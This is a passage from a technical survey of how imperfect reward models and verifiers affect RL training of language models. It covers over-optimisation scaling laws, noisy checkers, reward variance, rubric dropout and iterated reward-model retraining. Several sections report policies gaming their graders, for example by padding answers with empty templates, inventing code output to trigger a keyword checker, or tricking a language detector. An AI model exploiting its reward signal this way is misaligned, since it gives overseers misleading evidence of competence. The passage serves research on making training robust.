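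Training uses only the answers the model samples. Shang and colleagues' main experiments sampled about 78,000 answers per run, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance would appear in fewer than one run in ten. The ideal KL-penalised policy can give such an answer almost every time if v overrates it by ten points, but a training run of this length would probably never sample it. Because this protection comes from stopping early, it gets weaker the longer a developer trains.

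### Random errors

Gradient training also tolerates errors that vary at random. This is easiest to see with a verifier, a program that marks answers right or wrong, for example by running tests on code. Suppose it accepts a fraction ρ₊ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ₋ of right ones, at random. Wrong answers then score ρ₊ on average and right ones 1 − ρ₋. Every answer's average lead over V is what it would have been with a perfect verifier, multiplied by

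J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

As long as J is positive, such errors slow training without changing its direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives this formula, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reproduced the predicted boundary at J = 0 in programming tasks with artificial noise.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports how much such noise lowers performance. With both error rates at 5%, the trained model's peak score on unit tests was 0.892. With both at 40%, the peak was still 0.851, even though J falls from 0.9 to 0.2. A run with both rates at 50%, where the verdicts are coin flips, peaked at 0.781, so the 40% run kept about 60% of the 5% run's gain over coin-flip verdicts. All of these runs used the same random seed, so small differences between them may be chance.

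A learned reward model usually makes systematic errors rather than random ones. It gives the same text the same score every time, so if it overrates apologies, it does so consistently. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

### When a correct score slows training

Shang and colleagues' most surprising result is that a wrong score can be better than the right one. They simulated a policy with five possible answers. Applied to the ibuprofen question, the best answer explains the risk and is worth 1, but the base policy gives it only 5% of the time. A mediocre answer, which only says to ask a pharmacist, is worth 0.8 and is given 50% of the time. Three bad answers are each worth −1 and are each given 15% of the time.

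With correct scores, the initial average score is zero. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre answer's at 0.4. Because probabilities must sum to one, the mediocre answer's faster rise makes the best answer less likely at first. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. It then barely changes, because the average score V is close to 0.8 and the best answer is rare.

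If v instead scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer is above average, and probability moves straight to it. Solving the equation for both cases gives these results, which aren't in the paper:

| Score for the mediocre answer | Best answer, time 5 | Average true value, time 5 | Best answer, time 15 | Average true value, time 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 2% | 0.60 | 1% | 0.74 |
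| −1 (wrong) | 12% | about 0 | 90% | 0.86 |

The error harms training at first and helps only later, so a developer with a small training budget would do better with the correct scores.

By the general theorem, the error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough. If that answer's initial probability is p, training with correct scores takes time that grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13), while training with the error takes time that grows no faster than 1/p. Because these exponents are nearly equal, making the best answer a million times rarer increases the guaranteed ratio between the two times only about threefold, although the actual ratio may be larger.

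The theorem also assumes that answers share no features. If the best and mediocre answers have opposing features, the policy stalls for even longer with correct scores, and in some cases it never reaches the best answer. If they have similar features, rewarding the mediocre answer can make the best one more likely too. When they are similar enough, scoring the mediocre answer low stops the policy from ever learning the best one, so the same error becomes harmful. The best answer to the ibuprofen question also includes advice to ask a pharmacist, so the two answers might well be similar. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

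### Errors that stall training

Shang and colleagues describe two kinds of harmful error. In the familiar kind, v scores a bad answer above the best one, and training moves the policy towards the bad answer. In the other, v scores a bad answer above the base policy's average but below the best answer. If the bad answer is more common than the best one, the policy can stall on it.

For example, suppose the answer with 50% probability is dangerous and has a true value of −1, but v scores it at 0.8. The scores are the same as in the first row of the table, so training goes the same way. At time 15 the policy gives the dangerous answer about 95% of the time, and average true value has fallen from −0.90 to −0.98.

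A perfect optimiser would have had zero regret with the same v, because v gives the best answer the highest score. With gradient training, it isn't enough for v to score a bad answer below the best one if the bad answer is common and still scores above average.

Partial credit can have a similar effect. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave one point only if the answer met both. When one constraint was much easier for the base policy than the other, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because that reward depends on the policy sampling enough fully correct answers early in training.

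When the two constraints were about equally likely at the start, both rewards tended to work. In other cases, the policy learned both constraints from partial credit even though one started out much more likely, so the initial probabilities alone don't determine whether a reward works.

### What the model leaves out

These theorems rely on three simplifications. The first is that the policy is a linear softmax with fixed features. A neural network learns new features during training, so answers that start out unrelated may later affect each other.

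The second is exact gradients, which include every possible answer, however rare. Real algorithms estimate the gradient from a few samples. RLOO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, compares each sampled answer with the others for the same question. As with best-of-4 sampling, v's ranking of bad answers matters whenever every sample is bad. Errors in that ranking tend to cancel over many batches, but a good answer that never appears in a batch can't be reinforced. Shang and colleagues repeated their five-answer simulation with sampled gradients and found the same stalling, though the best answer always started with a probability of at least 5%.

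The third is that there is only one prompt. An error that rarely comes up for one question may come up often for another. A policy that almost never invents trials when asked about ibuprofen might do so often when asked about herbal remedies. If v rewards the invented trials there, the policy could start inventing them for ibuprofen too, because a language model can carry a habit from one question to another. Proposition 2 doesn't cover this.

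### An accuracy score that forgives some errors

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of answers, which counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues proposed a version that counts a wrong ranking as correct if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt.

They tested it by training four small language models, each with 13 different reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true value function, both to label preferences and to measure final success. For each language model, they checked how well the two kinds of accuracy predicted which reward models would raise true reward most.

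The forgiving score usually predicted this better than plain accuracy. This was generally also true with a different dataset, a different reward model as the true value function, or a GPT model judging the answers. But in the main experiment the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so this is weak evidence even for the better score.

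For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This model hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so its own answers probably scored so low that few rejected answers fell below their average, which would leave almost no errors for the forgiving score to ignore.

Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs whose answers the policy was more likely to produce. If v only has to be accurate on the visited distribution, this weighting should have improved the predictions, but it didn't consistently help.

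That doesn't refute the suggestion, because the weights came from the policy before training rather than from the answers it produced later. They also used an average probability per token (a word or part of a word), because the probability of a whole answer shrinks rapidly as the answer gets longer. And the pairs came from an existing dataset, so they may have included few of the answers that training eventually favoured.

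### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Training can be slow even if v ranks every pair of answers correctly, because its scores for the policy's answers may differ too little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, which is the variance of v's scores over the answers that a policy gives to a prompt. When this variance is low, the gradient is close to zero, much as with the tied rubric scores.

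They proved that the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. A complementary theorem in *MMR1* (2025) shows that the expected improvement per step is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. The paper uses this result to choose training prompts.

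Razin and colleagues also compared two extreme reward models. One ranks every pair correctly but gives all answers almost the same score, and training with it can be arbitrarily slow. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one very good answer far above the rest. Training with this second model takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is that answer's initial probability. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

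A developer can't fix low variance by multiplying all the scores by a constant, because that also amplifies the noise in the sampled gradients. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling didn't change the pattern of their results.

In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open language model, separately with five ordinary reward models, the true reward, and a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. The ordinary models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Training with the ordinary models still raised true reward much faster than training with the perfectly accurate one, and during the first couple of epochs at least one of them did better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from the ordinary models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

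Razin and colleagues made the perfectly accurate model artificially, by shrinking the true reward's scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts, so the policy learned almost nothing from those prompts. Including this model helps explain why accuracy was negatively correlated with true gains after the first epoch. Variance correlated at 0.83 with those gains, but this fell to between 0.26 and 0.41 in three variations with a smaller Pythia model. In all four experiments, an average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gains than variance alone.

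Initial variance doesn't predict the kind of stall seen in Shang and colleagues' simulation. The correct scores have an initial variance of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the scores with the beneficial error, but they still lead to a stall because their variance collapses once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time.

### The same reward model with different policies

Reward variance depends on which answers a policy gives, so a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues proved that one group of policies can improve quickly with one reward model and arbitrarily slowly with another, while a second group does the reverse, even when all the policies start with the same average true reward.

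They found milder differences in practice. Among four public reward models, a different one gave the largest true gain for each of three small language models, though for one language model the top two reward models were too close to separate. RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the highest variance, always produced the largest rise in its own score but never the largest true gain, because it was also the least accurate on the language models' answers.

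Shang and colleagues' results include a much more extreme case, a small reward model called internlm2-1_8b-reward. The table compares the true gain it produced with the range for the other 12 reward models.

| Language model | Gain with internlm2-1_8b | Gains with the other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 | 0.212 to 0.275 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.220 | 0.238 to 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | 0.348 to 0.457 |
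| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | 2.011 to 2.257 |

It was narrowly the best of the 13 for OLMo but ruined two of the other three models. A GPT judge preferred the retrained Llama 1B's answers to the original model's in fewer than 1% of comparisons. On a second dataset, its effect on Llama 1B varied so much across three runs that the standard deviation was larger than the average loss.

Accuracy did not predict this. The reward model ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly, the sixth-best result of the 13. This figure was the same for every language model because the pairs were the same. The forgiving score for Llama 1B was 85.0%, also near the middle of the range. The two ruined policies had probably learned to give answers that this reward model greatly overrated, and a fixed set of pairs may contain no answers like them.

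## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Shang and colleagues knew that training had ruined two policies because they had used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true value function. Researchers call a function used this way the gold reward. They optimise a policy against a different function, v, and periodically score the policy's answers with both. Often v is a reward model trained on preferences derived from the gold reward. In other experiments, researchers design v to differ from the gold reward in a known way, as with the average-speed reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator.

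This design shows when the two scores part and how quickly. It can't show whether the gold reward resembles what people value.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later ones copy. Their gold reward was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

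The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The true reward climbs more steeply when α is larger and starts to fall earlier when β is larger. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

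As a made-up example, suppose the best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.2. Its slope is 1 − 0.4d, so the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it reaches the peak at about 1,400 samples.

| Samples | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

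The first 16 samples give 79% of the maximum gain, and sampling far past the peak loses little of that gain. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, since without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is β · d. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, so larger reward models did better because their β was smaller. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

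More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't change it. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

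At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised a policy's proxy score but not its gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. This is compatible with the large benefit of penalties in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, because a penalty can keep a policy from going past the point where the true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding about the penalty may be sensitive to the training settings.

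Gao and colleagues also think their method understates over-optimisation. The gold model and the proxies are the same kind of neural network, so they may share faults, and the understatement probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. They also point out that real labels can differ from what people actually want, which adds a source of over-optimisation that their experiment leaves out.

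*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements served as the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the formula may have no special significance.

### How much more data helps

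Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used the proxy to select or reweight them, rather than training policies with reinforcement learning.

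The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly as √(log M). This fitted much better than M or √M, though for the smallest proxy it was hardly distinguishable from log M. The pattern held when added noise changed about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also derived this growth from a simple model, in which true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The gain in true value is then at most

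σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the limit on KL divergence and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model they reveal nothing about any other answer. An optimiser can therefore do no better than find the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%.

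This means that accuracy among the best answers requires a lot of data. It also suggests letting K grow only as fast as log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one may let the optimiser start exploiting the proxy's errors.

### Why true reward can fall even without noise

A proxy can fail in this way without any random error. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) optimised proxies in thousands of small, artificial environments where they could calculate the true reward exactly. True reward fell at some point in roughly a fifth of the cases.

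In their geometric explanation, a policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible policies fill a shape with flat faces, and every reward function increases in a fixed direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, and then along that face. Aouad and colleagues summarise the result as saying that the best policies for the proxy and true rewards diverge when optimisation reaches a face where the two rewards conflict.

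Suppose the proxy reward is the number of useful warnings in a medical answer. The true reward is 0.8 for each warning minus 0.6 for each extra page, because patients stop reading longer answers. Training can add one warning without making the answer longer, which raises the true reward to 0.8. A second warning requires two extra pages, so the proxy rises from 1 to 2 but the true reward falls to 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. The proxy ignored length from the start, but this error did no harm until adding a warning also required adding pages.

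Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. It requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is 37° in this example. Training stops when the sum of this limit and the angle between the training direction and the proxy exceeds 90°, because further training might lower the true reward. Adding the second warning means moving at 63° to the proxy, which brings the sum to 100°. Training therefore stops after the first warning, where the true reward is highest.

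The rule is safe, but it can stop training when the true value could still rise. Suppose patients like the extra pages, so that each one adds 0.6 instead of subtracting it. The angle is still 37°, and the rule still stops training at a true value of 0.8, although continuing would have raised it to 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8. The rule stops there because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle. A developer also may not know the angle.

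### Dropping parts of a rubric

Training against rubrics also makes the gold score rise and then fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with a proxy judge, GPT-4o mini, that checked answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate benchmark, where both the proxy judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers. Sonnet's grades were the gold score.

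In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score rose to a peak of 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, the gold score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

When the proxy judge made an error, it nearly always accepted a criterion that the gold judge rejected. In the later part of the medical run, it did this for about 40% of the criteria. At step 600, the opposite error affected at most 3.1% of criteria in any run. By then many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little information. These answers belong in the second row of the earlier four-case table, with a low true value and a high proxy score.

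To address this problem, Yang and colleagues randomly leave out some criteria at each training step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are still comparable. A template that satisfies "well-organized" then earns reward for it only when that criterion is included. The table shows gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
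|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria hardly changed the peak score on the medical task and mainly reduced the later decline. The science score still fell by 16.4 points when half of the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points when none were. Dropping 60% of the criteria on the medical task was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

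Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differed most. This lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, from 28.2% in the ordinary run. The peak score was about the same, so the harm came afterwards. They suspect that the policy was learning to exploit these same criteria. Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance might suggest that the extra weight would help, since clearer differences in score speed up learning.

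The gold judge is another language model and can be wrong. If it were too strict throughout, its scores would all be lower, but they wouldn't fall while the proxy's rose. They could fall that way if the judge were biased against the style the policy was adopting, although the empty templates suggest that the answers really did get worse.

### False passes and false failures

Researchers can inject particular kinds of error into checkers that mark answers right or wrong. A false pass gives a wrong answer the top score, and a false failure gives a right answer the bottom score. If errors are random, both kinds count equally in the formula J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, but in experiments false passes have usually done more harm.

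*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks after training with different checkers. Accuracy was 48.4% with a correct checker, 47.8% with 10% false failures, and 46.8% with 10% false passes. *Rate or Fate?* reports a test with higher error rates on programming problems, where the model started at 12.8% and reached 20.8% with a correct checker. It reached 16.0% with a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs, and 14.6% with one that accepted 70% of incorrect programs. These two checkers both have a J of 0.3.

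The paper's equation for the speed of learning predicts this difference. In the equation, speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. About 87% of programs are wrong at the start, so very few pass when the errors are false failures, and the standard deviation is only 0.19. When the errors are false passes, most programs pass, and the standard deviation is 0.44. Learning should therefore start 2.3 times as fast with false failures. This advantage disappears when half of the programs are correct and then reverses, but these models never reached that point. The paper instead presents the difference as support for one of its theorems, which fits less well because the theorem is that training eventually converges faster when all the errors are false passes.

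The equation explains the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results less well, because about half of that model's answers were correct. J also fails to predict some large differences between models. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for some training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, compared with 76% when none did. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

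### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using checkers that made a chosen mistake every time. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

False failures, in which the checker rejects a correct answer, mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer that two models wrote in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive English words that made the software misidentify the language. Both then learned arithmetic.

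The two-distribution inequality treats underrating a good answer and overrating a bad one as equally harmful. Here the underrated answers did less harm because the models could find equally good ones that the checker accepted. If a checker rejected every answer to a class of questions, the models would have no accepted answers to switch to, and Egashira and colleagues note that training on those questions couldn't help.

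False passes did more lasting damage, and the amount depended on what triggered them. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". In *Checking the Checkers*, policies trained with these checkers reached final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. A policy could begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but the policies rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and made up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that gave wrong results.

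Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured how common it was in the base policy's answers and whether those answers were better or worse than average. Common phrases associated with bad answers led to collapse. Rare phrases associated with bad answers usually became rarer, because training also rewarded correct answers, which seldom contained them. This agrees with Shang and colleagues' theorem that errors about sufficiently unlikely answers are benign. But rare phrases associated with good answers spread as those answers became more common, and true accuracy then stopped improving. Shang and colleagues' theory also allows for this kind of spillover.

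A checker that makes fewer errors can still produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted any answer close enough to the correct total, whether too high or too low. They then corrected half of these false passes, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side. The corrected checker produced a worse policy, especially for the larger model. They suggest that accepting errors on both sides kept the policy centred on the correct total, while accepting them on one side pushed it away.

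Checkers in ordinary use also have false passes, and policies don't always exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a widely used set of programming tests that accepts some incorrect programs. According to *Checking the Checkers*, these false passes raised the training score by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and they didn't become more common over 800 steps. In another experiment described in the survey, researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

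Some checkers pass incorrect answers much more often than others. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that public tests for code caught 82% to 91% of incorrect answers, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13%. For both checkers, a rejection was far more informative than an acceptance. The paper therefore treats rejections as reliable evidence and accepted answers as unproven.

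### The three answers compared

These experiments are evidence that v need not be accurate everywhere. Every proxy that Gao and colleagues trained on enough data raised the gold score for a while, despite its errors. The leaky programming tests and the rare harmful phrases show that some errors, even false passes, may never matter.

Accuracy on the distribution the policy visits fits the results better, provided that the reward model stays accurate throughout training. The checker that accepted approximate totals rejected most wrong answers at first, but by about step 50 it was accepting nearly all the wrong answers the policy gave. A developer who measured its accuracy only at the start would have greatly overestimated its accuracy later in training.

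It is not enough for a reward model to be accurate only among good answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a policy trained on mathematics problems with a judge that sometimes approved empty answers. In 5 of 10 runs the policy collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. An empty answer is about as bad as an answer can be, but the judge gave it the top score, so it was never in the low-value region.

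Wentworth's loophole concerns errors that leave bad answers with low scores. The checker experiments can't test it directly, because a right-or-wrong checker gives every failed answer zero and so can't rank one failure above another. Gao and colleagues' curves can't isolate it either, because they combine the effects of errors about all answers. A direct test would shuffle the proxy's scores among the worst half of the base policy's answers, leave the other scores alone, and compare the gold curves with and without the shuffle. Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts only a small difference under weak optimisation and almost none under strong optimisation. Under Shang and colleagues' analysis, the difference could be larger early in training, because some answers in the worst half may still score above the policy's average.

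## Retraining the reward model on what the optimiser produces

The checker that accepted approximate totals worked well until the policy moved to answers the checker misjudged. If v only has to be accurate on the outputs the optimiser produces, a developer can label those outputs and retrain v on them.

### The loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The developer samples answers from the current policy.
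2. Raters compare the answers in pairs.
3. The developer trains the reward model on these comparisons, often together with the old ones.
4. The developer optimises the policy against the new reward model, which changes the answers that the next round will sample.

The comparisons are on-policy when the raters make them, but step 4 moves the policy away from them. Suppose ordinary answers to medical questions score 5, which is correct, while v wrongly scores two kinds of bad answer 12. One kind is mostly apology, and the base policy gives it once in a thousand answers. The other cites invented trials, and the base policy gives it once in a million. The table shows the ideal policy with a KL penalty of strength 0.5, assuming that raters correct v's score for any kind of answer that makes up at least 1% of the policy's output and that nothing else changes.

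| Kind of answer | Base policy | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly apology | 0.1% | 99.8% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Invented trials | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 55% | about 0% |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.1% | 45% | about 100% |

After round 1, raters see almost nothing but apologies. If they read 200 answers, there is an 82% chance that none cites an invented trial. Once v scores apologies correctly, answers that cite invented trials score highest, so the next policy cites them more than half the time. If v had many errors like these, the loop might need many rounds. A developer who threw away the old comparisons might also see the apologies return, because nothing in the latest data would count against them.

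On-policy labels reduce the chosen policy's average overestimate in the two-distribution inequality, but they don't directly reduce the rival's average underestimate. If v scores a correct one-sentence warning too low because it is short, the policy stops writing such warnings and raters stop seeing them, so the error can persist through every round of retraining.

### Pong and Llama 2

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loop to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips while the policy and the reward model kept learning. The clips covered less than 1% of the agents' experience. Raters made comparisons most often early on, and the rate halved each time the length of training doubled. This schedule gave the agent a reasonable reward model from the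 start and still let the model adapt to new situations.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The resulting agents did poorly, and some behaved oddly. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The comparisons in this test came from the game's real score, so rater mistakes can't explain the result. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips probably contained little evidence that scoring was good. If so, the reward model's main error was to undervalue scoring, and later comparisons could correct it only if the agent sometimes scored.

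*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chatbot, describes the same practice on a much larger scale. Annotators supplied over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta used them to train five successive versions of the chatbot. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of the latest version's answers, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of answer it wasn't trained on. The report cites earlier research for this claim.

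Meta also kept older comparisons from public datasets, because they did no visible harm and the team thought they might help prevent reward hacking. Annotators marked how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the difference was large. This recovers some of the information about magnitude that plain comparisons leave out.

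The policy could lose abilities too. Up to and including the third version, Meta trained each chatbot only on the best-scoring answers from the version before it, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. According to *Llama 2*, adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed such problems.

### Four rounds with a gold reward

Meta's account can't show how much the fresh comparisons helped, because the chatbot changed in many ways between versions. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the loop under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their proxies had 70 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion supplied the labels. In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy, and optimised the policy for 6,000 steps.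 They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and ended below zero. When each round restarted from the base policy, the score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained in every version.

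The best version pooled the comparisons from all rounds, so its last proxy had four times as much data as its first, which could explain some of the improvement. But another version trained each proxy only on the latest round's comparisons and also avoided the collapse. Its last proxy had no more data than its first, so the improvement must have come from which answers the labels covered. Pooling still gave higher gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

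Restarting from the base policy in each round worked best. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it couldn't recover from over-optimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. They think this happened because the policy's answers had become less varied, which left fewer good ones to reinforce. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's final policy and the policy that round had started from gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

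The loop of optimising a policy and retraining the reward model on its answers may never settle. A reward model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the answers it leads to would produce the same model. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining reaches such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Policy optimisation generally breaks this condition.

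A stable reward model can still be bad. For example, a model that undervalues one-sentence warnings could be stable because its policy would never write any, so retraining on the policy's outputs would never reveal the mistake.

### One round of labels, or none

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested whether a reward model learns more from the answers of the policy it will later train. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward model was the much larger Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before giving a score. They sampled 16 answers from the policy to each of many hard mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B marked the answers right or wrong, which gave 18,774 training examples for the reward model. They then used the reward model, without reference answers, to train the policy on 3,000 problems.

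| Reward model | Mathematics, average of five tests | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.20 | 15.57 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model | 35.96 | 16.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no extra training | 41.29 | 16.36 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 41.88 | 16.48 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.41 | 18.75 |

Training the reward model on the policy's answers added about 1.5 points in mathematics. The resulting reward model generally produced better policies than the larger model that had labelled its data, although the untrained Qwen3-32B produced the better policy on one of the five mathematics tests. Aggarwal and colleagues also report that reward models trained on other models' answers gave poor signals for improving the policy, so extra training alone wasn't enough. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the base policy's mediocre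 answers were better training data than excellent answers from Gemini.

All of these labels came from the policy as it was before training. The experiment therefore supports starting with on-policy data, but it doesn't test whether updating the reward model later would have helped.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept updating the reward model without new labels. Their reward model also learns to predict the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. Answers that score well above this prediction count as good and those well below it as bad, and training pushes the two groups' scores further apart. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. With the policy frozen, it reached only 76.5%, so more than half of this small gain depended on the policy changing. With a weaker policy, accuracy reached 76.7% when the policy kept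 changing and 76.4% when it was frozen.

This method adds no information about what people want. If v scores an apology well above the average, the method treats the apology as a good answer and raises its score further, whereas a doctor would have marked it down. The method can sharpen distinctions that v already makes mostly correctly, but it also reinforces v's confident mistakes. Its accuracy also depends on the learned prediction. When Wang and colleagues replaced that prediction with the plain average of each group's scores, accuracy fell to about 69%.

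### A reward model that works for one policy

A policy that performs well doesn't prove that its reward model is accurate. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this retraining loop with one policy, which they call the sampler. They then froze the final reward model and used it to train a new policy, the relearner, from scratch.

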